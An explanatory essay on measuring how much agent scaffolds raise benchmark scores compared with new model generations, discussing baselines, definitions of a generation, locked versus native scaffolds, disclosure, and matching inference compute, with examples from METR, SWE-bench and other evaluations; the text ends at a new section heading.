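# Measuring scaffolding gains against the gains between model generations

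## Models, scaffolds, inference compute and generations

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To use one for practical work, such as fixing a software bug, engineers surround it with more software, called a *scaffold* or *harness*. The scaffold gives the model instructions, carries out the commands in its replies and returns the results to it. The model and scaffold together are called an *agent*. Engineers can therefore raise an agent's score on a test by improving the scaffold around the same model or by putting a newer model in the same scaffold.

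Researchers disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times. They attributed 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard with 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after adjusting for price and for the test. The scientific study had only two scaffolds, both simple loops around the model, while the leaderboard mostly compared one general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds that engineers had built for a particular test. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement.

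### One coding task in a plain loop

A bare model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), explains that such a model has no loop and no memory from one call to the next. The model can write a command, but another program has to run it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example task in which an agent must fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. Automated tests then check that the program rejects both empty and null (missing) passwords.

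The mini-swe-agent scaffold, which a team at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon wrote as a minimal reference, is about the smallest that can attempt this. It gives the model a single tool, a shell that can run any command on the test machine. A run might start with the scaffold assembling a prompt from general instructions, a description of the shell and the text of the task, and sending it to the model. The reply contains some reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for the word "password" in the login code. The scaffold runs the search, appends the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. Over the next few rounds, the model's commands print a file, change a line in it and start the tests. Suppose the program now rejects the empty password but still accepts the null one. The scaffold adds the error message to the prompt like any other output, and the next reply contains a second edit.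 Eventually a reply signals that the work is complete, the loop ends, and the graders run their own tests on the result.

Researchers call this act-and-observe cycle ReAct. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open coding scaffolds for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven use ReAct as their main control structure. The commercial tools in that group are larger but have the same core. For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex repeats the cycle until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

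### The same task in a richer scaffold

Together, the 13 scaffolds show what an engineer could add to the login repair, though none of them has every possible part.

The prompt can include much more than the task. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds the prompt from modules: a persona, notes from earlier sessions, advice on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of conduct, and "skills", which contain know-how for a particular domain.

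Better tools shorten the search for the fault. AutoCodeRover, one of the scaffolds in Rombaut's sample, can rank the parts of a program by how often failing tests run them and how rarely passing tests do, then show the model the top five. For the login fault, these would probably include the password check, which the model in the plain loop had to find by searching for words.

The control loop can also take decisions away from the model. Mini-swe-agent runs the tests only if the model's reply contains the command to run them. Aider, a scaffold for interactive use, can run the tests after an edit whether or not the reply contains that command, and it calls the model again with the errors if any test fails. Agentless goes further and replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of stages that narrow the search from files to functions to lines and then produce patches.

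Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a growing history. Every model has a *context window*, the most text it can handle in one call, and mini-swe-agent crashes when a run exceeds it. Other scaffolds compact the history. OpenCode first removes old command output, except for the most recent 40,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and then has a model summarise the rest. Gemini CLI adds another call to check whether its summary lost anything important. Memory in the stricter sense means notes that survive into later sessions, for instance that the login tests need a certain setting. Scaffolds for everyday programming tend to have it, while those that researchers built for benchmarks mostly start each task without notes from earlier ones.

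A scaffold may also start *subagents*, which each do part of the job and return a result. For example, a subagent with read-only tools could explore the login code, which keeps pages of search output out of the main agent's history. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, contrasts ReAct with Triframe in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Triframe is a scaffold that calls an advisor subagent before every action.

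Finally, the scaffold can attempt the repair several times and submit one result. In SWE-agent's retry mode, the scaffold runs several complete attempts, each with its own loop, and a reviewer model picks the best. Agentless samples patches independently, about 40 in its original paper, and chooses one by majority vote. Because these parts combine freely, Rombaut argues against sorting scaffolds into types. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds layer more than one control structure.

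Adding parts to a scaffold does not always improve the score. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents whose context grows very long, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's own agent scaffold than when the testers ran it natively. The runs suggest that this happened because the model started many subagents to collect quiz and assignment data without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing useful, so the model had to do the work itself with much of its context already full.

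### Inference compute, and why a scaffold changes it

*Inference* is the step in which a model turns a prompt into a reply. *Inference compute* is the computation an agent uses for inference while it works on a task. Evaluators measure it in tokens, money, time or arithmetic operations.

Even the plain loop uses more inference compute than its short replies suggest, because every call sends the whole history again. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Ten calls then send 65,000 input tokens in total, and twenty calls send 230,000, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the input by about three and a half. Providers reduce the compute needed by caching, or reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin explains that with caching, the compute used for sampling grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. But the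 cache works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the text of the old one. A scaffold that changes its list of tools partway through a run loses the saving, so it can cost more money than another scaffold with the same token budget.

Most of what a richer scaffold adds requires more model calls. Five attempts at the login repair take roughly five times the compute of one, plus whatever the reviewer uses. AutoCodeRover makes a separate model call in each search round to convert the model's prose into a well-formed tool request, which can add 15 calls to a task. Some parts reduce compute instead, such as compaction, which shortens the prompt, and a good search tool, which saves steps. On one science benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. In the most extreme cases in their data, a specialised scaffold matched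 the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost.

So changing the scaffold nearly always changes the compute as well, and evaluators have to decide how to handle that. They usually set a *budget*, a cap on the resources the agent may use on each task before the run ends.

### What "base model" means

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The resulting *pretrained model* continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an agent. Developers then train it further to produce the *released model* that customers use. An agent benchmark tests the released model in a scaffold, with a budget.

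Authors use "base model" for both pretrained and released models. METR (2024) tested the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023, as well as the pretrained model, which needed a demonstration in the prompt to behave like an agent. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different "base model", meaning the pretrained one. Ríos-García and colleagues apply the term to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all released models. A gain "over the base model" includes the effect of later training if the term is used as METR uses it, but not if it is used as Ríos-García and colleagues use it. Comparing two such figures may therefore mean comparing the effect of a scaffold with the combined effect of a scaffold and months of training.

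### Scores and gains

Some notation keeps these things apart. METR (2026) writes an agent's score as a function of expenditure and, for most of its reports, reads the function off at one fixed expenditure. Since an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the score has three arguments:

S(m, h, b) = the score of model m in scaffold h with budget b

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. The budget is a separate variable because the same pair scores differently under different budget caps.

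The *scaffolding gain* is the change in score when the scaffold changes from h₀ to h₁ and the model and budget stay the same:

S(m, h₁, b) − S(m, h₀, b)

The *generational gain* is the change when a newer model m₁ replaces an older model m₀ in the same scaffold at the same budget:

S(m₁, h, b) − S(m₀, h, b)

The ratio of the scaffolding gain to the generational gain is 1 when the scaffold helps as much as the new model. The ratio is useless when the generational gain is close to zero, because a tiny measurement error can then make it enormous. The analyst chooses what counts as one generation. The June 2023 update of GPT-4, for example, was a newer model, but few people would call it a new generation.

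It is hard to hold the scaffold h constant when the model m changes. Codex loads different instructions for different models, and Aider chooses among 13 edit formats according to what a model handles well, so "the same scaffold" may send two models different prompts. The version of Codex that Rombaut read also calls four different models, one of them only to judge whether commands are safe. If such helper models change along with the main one, the measured gain between generations includes their contribution too. The analyst has to either fix the helpers as part of h or send every call to m.

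An invented example shows how much depends on these definitions. In it, budget 1 is some number of tokens per task, and budget 4 is four times that number.

| | Plain loop, budget 1 | Plain loop, budget 4 | Scaffold, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| New model | 52% | 62% | 66% |

A team runs the old model in a plain loop at budget 1 and scores 40%. It then builds a scaffold that uses four times the budget, and the score rises 15 points to 55%. When the new model comes out, the team runs it in the original loop at the original budget and scores 52%, a gain of 12 points. The scaffold's gain is 1.25 times the new generation's, so the scaffold looks more valuable.

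The 15-point gain, however, combines the effects of the scaffold and the extra compute. The old model reaches 48% in the plain loop with budget 4, so extra compute accounts for 8 of the 15 points, and the scaffolding gain at a matched budget is 55 − 48 = 7 points. The new model scores 62% in the plain loop at the same budget, so the generational gain is 62 − 48 = 14 points. The ratio of the scaffolding gain to the generational gain therefore falls to 7/14, or 0.5.

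Even at a matched budget, the scaffold's gain depends on the model. On the new model it adds only 66 − 62 = 4 points, 3 fewer than on the old one. This difference is the *interaction* between scaffold and model, and it also makes the generational gain smaller inside the scaffold (66 − 55 = 11 points) than in the plain loop (14 points). Going from the old model in a plain loop to the new model in the scaffold, all at budget 4, yields 18 points. Adding the scaffold first attributes 7 of these points to the scaffold and 11 to the model, while changing the model first attributes 4 to the scaffold and 14 to the model. Both divisions are correct, but the ratio of scaffold gain to model gain is 0.64 in the first and 0.29 in the second, so a published ratio means little unless it is reported with the models, scaffolds and budget used.

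### Who needs the comparison

Safety evaluators test whether a model could do serious harm, often before its release. Other people will later put the model in better scaffolds and use more compute on each task. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a single benchmark score hides how much compute the agent was allowed to use. AISI's own results suggest that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. Evaluators who know how much better scaffolds usually raise scores can judge how far a released model's score may rise before its successor arrives.

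Forecasters have to project progress from both scaffolding and new model generations. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, expressed the effect of scaffolds, tools and similar additions as an equivalent increase in training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, which grew out of work at SaferAI, examines how much such additions contribute over time, partly to inform risk assessments. The paper acknowledges that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

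The top entry on a leaderboard may rank first because of its model, its scaffold or its budget. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, has a full leaderboard for systems of every kind and a separate view in which every model runs in mini-swe-agent with only a shell. Only the separate view comes close to comparing models, and even there the maintainers caution that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-swe-agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 receives them as structured tool calls.

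## Choosing the baseline and defining one generation

Whether a scaffold seems to add more than a new model does depends on the baseline and on what counts as a new model. An experiment METR published in March 2024 shows how much the baseline matters, because METR followed one model from its pretrained version up to an elaborate scaffold.

### METR's 2024 experiment

METR wanted a rough estimate of how much more capable an agent could become after an evaluation, through further work by the developer or by people who had stolen the weights. It built four scaffolds, which roughly retrace its own scaffolding work over the previous year. The "basic" scaffold reads actions out of the model's text and offers two tools, a shell and Python. "Chat" uses OpenAI's message format, in which the model requests tools in a fixed structure. "All tools" adds better prompts and tools for structured reasoning,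 file editing, browsing and images. In "all tools + RM", the model proposes eight actions at every step, and a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate each action, picks one. METR made the reward model by training a copy of the acting model on 8,947 human ratings. Although the reward model required training, this setup still counts as a scaffold because the acting model's weights stayed the same.

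METR ran the basic scaffold with three versions of GPT-4 (the pretrained model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update), then ran the other three scaffolds with the June version. It also ran all four scaffolds with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 195 tasks came from 12 families and included programming puzzles, server faults, two very easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment, but question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight. METR had used none of the tasks to develop or train its agents. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens on a task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

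| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 GPT-4, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 GPT-4, all tools + reward model | 38 ± 6% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI's post-training added 25 points (METR's summary gives 26, presumably from unrounded scores), and METR's scaffolding added 8 more. METR found the post-training gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best scaffold. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and 195 tasks may have been too few to detect a gain of that size.

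METR listed reasons why its numbers could be too high or too low. It kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that ability. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and more effort would probably have raised the 5% and shrunk the 25-point gain.

METR could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left several obvious techniques untried. It also developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better if METR had put equal effort into it, which would make the gap between the two models smaller and the scaffolding gain larger by comparison.

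### Where to start counting

METR's comparison implies that GPT-4 scored about 25 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. If that difference counts as one generation, METR's best agent gained about a third of a generation (8 points) over the June 2023 release in the basic scaffold, and 1.3 generations (33 points) over the pretrained model.

Using the pretrained model as the baseline measures the combined gain from all later training and scaffolding. That would matter to someone estimating what outsiders could build from leaked pretrained weights. The pretrained model is a poor baseline for measuring the scaffold alone, since most of the gain in METR's case came from OpenAI's training.

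A released model without tools is the right baseline for measuring what tools and a loop add to a chatbot. This baseline works well on question-answering tests, because the model can attempt every question with or without tools. On a task such as the login repair, the model without tools could describe a fix but could not edit the file, so it would score zero and the scaffolding gain would equal the agent's whole score.

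A gain over a simple loop measures what further engineering adds once the model can already act, while a gain over the best public scaffold measures what a new scaffold adds to those anyone can download. The two gains can differ greatly, as in the results Guo and colleagues collected for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 52.8% in mini-swe-agent, 63.2% in the larger SWE-agent with its tools, and 63.7% in the vendor's own scaffold. The vendor's scaffold therefore gained 10.9 points over the simple loop but only half a point over the better public scaffold. These scores came from different sources, and Guo and colleagues warn that reasoning settings and retries do not always match across them.

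For most comparisons with a new model, the simple loop is the best choice of the four. Other teams can reproduce it, and old and new models can both run in it. The best public scaffold changes from month to month, so a gain measured against it should be reported with the date of the comparison.

A simple baseline loop still has to work properly. METR also tried two public scaffolds with the same model, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold. The ReAct agent did very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. A team that switched from either scaffold to METR's best one would have reported a larger gain than a team that started from the basic scaffold, and part of that gain would have come from removing faults.

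A scaffold can also be a weak baseline because it is poorly suited to the task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton, has a general-purpose scaffold for many kinds of test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of the tasks in the general-purpose scaffold and 68% in the SWE-agent scaffold. The 34-point difference mostly measures how badly a general-purpose scaffold can do at software repair. It is little evidence of how much an engineer could add to a scaffold that already suits the task.

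### What counts as one generation

By leaving out GPT-4 Turbo, METR in effect defined a generation by its pretraining run. The March and June versions of GPT-4 then belong to one generation, as does any later version built on the same pretrained model. This definition separates pretraining from everything that follows it, but outsiders often have to guess which models share a pretraining run, as METR did.

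The *next release in one family* is easier to observe. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, tracked the Claude Opus family from version 4.1 in August 2025 to version 4.7 in April 2026, using 30 tasks from each of three kinds of work. Scores on all three rose throughout. However, the improvement from one release to the next varies widely within families. The Chinese developer MiniMax released M2, M2.1 and M2.5 within three and a half months and refers to the earlier ones as "previous generations". The gain from a scaffold could easily be larger than the gain from one such release and much smaller than the gain from a year of them.

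If only *frontier records* count, a new generation begins when a model beats the best earlier score. This avoids treating every minor release as a generation, but a new family release may not qualify either. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Which models set records also depends on the test, and a record can be partly luck when several models of similar ability are released together.

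An analyst can define a generation as a *fixed calendar interval* and compare the best models available on two dates, perhaps a year apart, regardless of their names. This suits forecasters, who need progress per year, but it does not measure the effect of any particular upgrade.

Results from the HAL leaderboard show how much the gain from one generation can vary with these definitions on a single test. Its *Claude Code* page lists four Anthropic models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. All four ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 46.7%, Opus 4.1 (August) 42.2%, Sonnet 4.5 (September) 62.2% and Opus 4.5 (November) 77.8%.

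| Definition of a generation | Models compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Next release, Sonnet family | Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Next release, Opus family | Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 35.6 |
| Next record among the four | Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Best of the four, May and November 2025 | Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 | 31.1 |

A scaffold that added 15 points would equal about one generation by the Sonnet definition but less than half of one by the Opus definition. Opus 4.1 scored below the older Sonnet 4, so it set no record. An analyst can name both models and their release dates so that a reader who prefers another definition can convert the result.

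### When training takes over the scaffold's work

Even with a fixed baseline and a fixed definition of a generation, the same improvement can count as scaffolding one year and as a better model the next. As a small example, the scaffold for the pretrained GPT-4 included a demonstration in the prompt. METR could leave it out for the released versions because those versions had been trained to follow instructions.

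Planning has also moved from the scaffold into the model. Engineers have often added a planning step to a scaffold by prompting the model to break the task down before it acts. MiniMax reports that M2.5 does this before writing any code, and that the behaviour emerged during training. The company trained the model in hundreds of thousands of task environments using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. The company's training software can connect to any agent scaffold, so the model learns to work in many of them. A planning step that helped an older model probably adds less to a model trained this way.

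Suppose a planning step adds 6 points to an old model's score, and the next model plans equally well unprompted. In the plain loop, the new model then scores 6 points higher than the old one, matching the old model with the planning step, and it gains nothing when the step is added. An analyst who measures the effect of the planning step before the new model's release credits the 6 points to the scaffold, while an analyst who later compares the two models in the plain loop credits them to the new generation.

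METR used human ratings, through a reward model, to choose among the acting model's proposed actions, so the result was a scaffolding gain. If METR had trained the acting model on those ratings instead, any improvement would have counted as a training gain.

Some scaffolds complete so much of the task themselves that a better model can't score much higher. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own earlier test, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. With that scaffold, the measured gain between model generations would have been close to zero for almost any pair of models.

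The researchers then let the models make those decisions and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models now scored between zero, for two older open models, and 0.974 out of 1, for Claude Fable 5. The scoring rule also had to change, because the original gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a benchmark should either let the model make every decision the benchmark claims to measure, or present its scores as those of the whole system.

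### One locked scaffold or each model's own

An analyst can run all the models in one *locked* scaffold, or run each in its *native* scaffold, the one its developer built for it. Measuring the generational gain requires a locked scaffold. Comparing models in their native scaffolds measures how much better the new product is than the old one, which includes any improvement the developer made to the scaffold between releases.

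A locked scaffold can favour some models over others, though. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran its comparison on SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the locked scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives the model only a terminal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost the same as the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 but 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38.3% to 50.7%. Opus 4.5 was therefore slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in the locked scaffold but about three points behind in the developers' own scaffolds. OpenAI may well have trained its models to work with Codex's tools, in which case part of Codex's apparent advantage came from training.

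The ranking can change among public scaffolds too. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) reports results for 12 models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Claude Code (37.8%) and OpenCode (29.7%), but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline at 31.2%. A comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Cline alone would therefore show no generational gain in tasks solved.

An older scaffold may understate progress between models for the same reason. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) introduces a new scaffold and compares it with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 added 0.9 points with SWE-agent (42.7% to 43.6%) and 7.2 points with the new scaffold (45.5% to 52.7%). The SWE-agent scores match those on Scale's leaderboard, which have margins of error of about 3.6 points, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two gains.

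HAL's developers first tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in the scaffold they used for other models. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better. They checked his results, corrected some grading errors, and declared the benchmark solved.

With a native scaffold, the developer chooses the scaffold, the reasoning effort and sometimes even the tasks, and these choices can distort a generational gain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's reported scores rose by 1.8 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (51.6% to 53.4%), while CAIS measured a rise of 5.3 points in Terminus-2 (51.4% to 56.7%). A 5-point gain from scaffolding would therefore equal almost three generations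 by Anthropic's figures and about one by CAIS's.

Epoch AI's setup is a reasonable compromise. Epoch AI gives every model the same tools, but it chose tools that belong to the two leading programming interfaces for coding models and have changed little over several model generations. As a result, neither developer's models have to use entirely unfamiliar tools.

The choice of baseline scaffold matters less for some models than for others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in each of mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode on a cleaned-up set of 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 and Inkling between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold.

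A comparison of the two gains should take its main result from the locked scaffold, then use native runs to check whether that scaffold holds one of the models back. METR did this kind of check in 2026, when it tried Claude Code and Codex alongside its usual scaffolds.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 as a leading example of the scaffold's influence. They report that it scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

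The lower score for Opus 4.5, 45.89% plus or minus 3.60 points, comes from a first-hand source, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The run used SWE-agent with a limit of 250 turns and no cap on cost.

The higher score, 55.4% for Claude Code, can be traced only to secondary pages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took it from a March 2026 page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. The later version of Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page no longer gives that score. A chart by Quesma (2026) does, but labels it "self-reported". *Confucius Code Agent* attributes a score of 52.0% for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffold to Anthropic's system card, while CAIS gives Anthropic's figure as 51.6%.

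A first-hand run of Claude Code produced a lower score. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that Augment Code ran Opus 4.5 in three commercial scaffolds on the same 731 tasks, and that Claude Code solved 49.75%. Augment sells Auggie, the scaffold that scored highest, so it had an interest in the result. It also took the SWE-agent score from Scale's leaderboard instead of running that scaffold itself.

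| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs, own run |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi, own run |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi, own run |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS, own run |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi, own run |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, according to Quesma |

With the first-hand scores, the gain from SWE-agent to Claude Code is 3.9 points instead of 9.5. Claude Code scores 1.7 points lower than Terminus-2, which is closer to a simple loop. The runs also differed in other ways. For example, CAIS hid each repository's history from the agent and allowed 100 minutes per task. The evidence supports a modest gain over SWE-agent, but the often-quoted 9.5 points should carry little weight until someone publishes the run behind the 55.4%.

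Scale's leaderboard also mixes scaffolds, although it is commonly described as standardised. According to its footnotes, the top five entries, including Opus 4.6 at 51.9%, ran in mini-swe-agent, while some other entries had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns. The 6-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on that leaderboard therefore can't be attributed to the change in model generation alone.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

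Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a description of its scaffold, mainly because of this kind of confusion. They think a comparison between models on long tasks is valid only if evaluators keep the scaffold fixed, or vary it deliberately and report its effect. They propose a "Harness Card" that covers the execution environment and budgets, tools, context handling, the control loop and retries, logging, output checks, and permissions. The card would not require anyone to use a particular scaffold.

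Their experiment supports disclosure better than it supports their broader claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest one added 8.5 to 13 points, whereas the best and worst models in any one scaffold were 2.5 to 5 points apart. But they had picked models with similar leaderboard scores, which kept the differences between models small. All three were also current models, so the experiment did not measure a generational gain.

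The measured gain also depends on the baseline here. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no way to shorten a long history. The middle scaffold had both, and moving from it to the fullest one added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. The models' rankings also changed between scaffolds, which the researchers treat as evidence of interaction between model and scaffold, but some of those rankings depended on a difference of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

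One objection is that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because customers buy them together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for someone choosing a product, but answer that a model ranking table is meant to describe the models. They leave open a harder problem, which is that a developer could try many scaffolds and disclose only the one that makes its model look best. A Harness Card would describe that scaffold accurately but wouldn't show how many others the developer had tried.

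Disclosure is still useful when it comes with more than one result. MiniMax reports that M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code with a replacement system prompt, averaged over four runs. It also reports 79.7% with the Droid scaffold and 76.1% with OpenCode. A rival's score of 78% would therefore fall within M2.5's range across scaffolds. Guo and colleagues' collection has a single row for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5", with scores from 73.2% to 80.9% in four scaffolds. Because that row combines two releases, it doesn't show how much of the 7.7-point range comes from the scaffold and how much from the newer model.

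## Separating the scaffold from the extra compute it uses

A new scaffold may raise a score by organising the model's work better, or only by making the model do more work. A team can name its baseline and disclose its scaffold without knowing which happened. To measure the effect of better organisation, an evaluator has to count the compute each system uses and give the old scaffold as much as the new one.

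### Counting the compute

Cached input, other input and output differ in cost, so a plain total of tokens can mislead. Of the 65,000 input tokens in the earlier example of a ten-call run, 54,000 can come from the provider's cache. Suppose the model also writes 3,000 tokens. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, combines the three kinds of token with weights that loosely follow prices:

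cost = cached input ÷ 60 + other input ÷ 6 + output

The run then costs 900 + 1,833 + 3,000, or about 5,700 units. Without the cache, the same tokens would cost about 13,800. Output costs slightly more than input here, but input grows faster as a run gets longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), found that input accounts for most of the high cost of coding agents. Output should include *reasoning tokens*, which the model writes while working out a reply and which the user may never see.

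Some of the input is the scaffold's own text. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code and 240 in a minimal scaffold with only a shell. Over 50 calls, these add up to 640,000 and 12,000 tokens, though caching removes most of the difference in cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code with Pi, a smaller scaffold, on the same models, tasks and prompts. Their success rates were similar, but Claude Code took 2 to 7 times as many turns and cost 5 to 30 times as much per success.

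The total should also include calls to subagents, reward models and judges. In METR's 2024 experiment, the reward model read eight proposed actions at every step. Judges can read more tokens than the main model writes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested a method that draws eight answers to a question and then asks the model to pick the best one. The method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, because the last call contains all eight answers. Counting only output tokens would understate the compute it uses.

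Failed attempts still use compute, so the total has to cover every task, not just the solved ones. It should also include tokens the scaffold wastes through its own faults. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 in five scaffolds and found that several started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and retries.

Runs that crash for technical reasons need a different rule. An agent that struggles runs longer, so it has more chances to hit a service failure. If the evaluator reruns only the crashed tasks, difficult runs get a second chance more often than easy ones. Rodionov therefore discarded and reran the whole set of tasks when one crashed beyond recovery.

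### Tokens, money, time or operations

When only the scaffold changes, a weighted token count like Rodionov's is usually the best quantity to match. Both sides use the same model, so a token costs the same for each, and the count does not depend on how busy the provider's servers were. Scaffolds that call a second model need a separate price for that model's tokens.

Tokens from different models are harder to compare, since a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Their monetary cost can be compared instead, but prices change. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends this measure for choosing a product but advises against it for scientific comparisons of models, partly because a developer with larger operations can charge less for the same work.

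Scaffolds can be compared at equal running time, which matters when a user is waiting or a task has a deadline. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives every agent the same number of hours and restarts any agent that stops early until the time runs out. Matching time favours scaffolds that make many calls at once, because sixteen independent attempts can run in parallel, while three rounds of criticism and revision have to run one after another.

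Arithmetic operations come closest to the physical work. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate them for a standard model that uses all its parameters on every token:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

The formula's first term covers the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in. The second covers attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to the text before it, and it grows with the length of that text. Outsiders can't apply the formula to most commercial models because the developers don't publish the sizes. Brown and colleagues compared two open Llama models at an equal number of operations. On three of four tests, many attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems than fewer attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model. On the fourth, competitive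 programming, the larger model was almost always the better use of the compute.

### Letting the old scaffold try again

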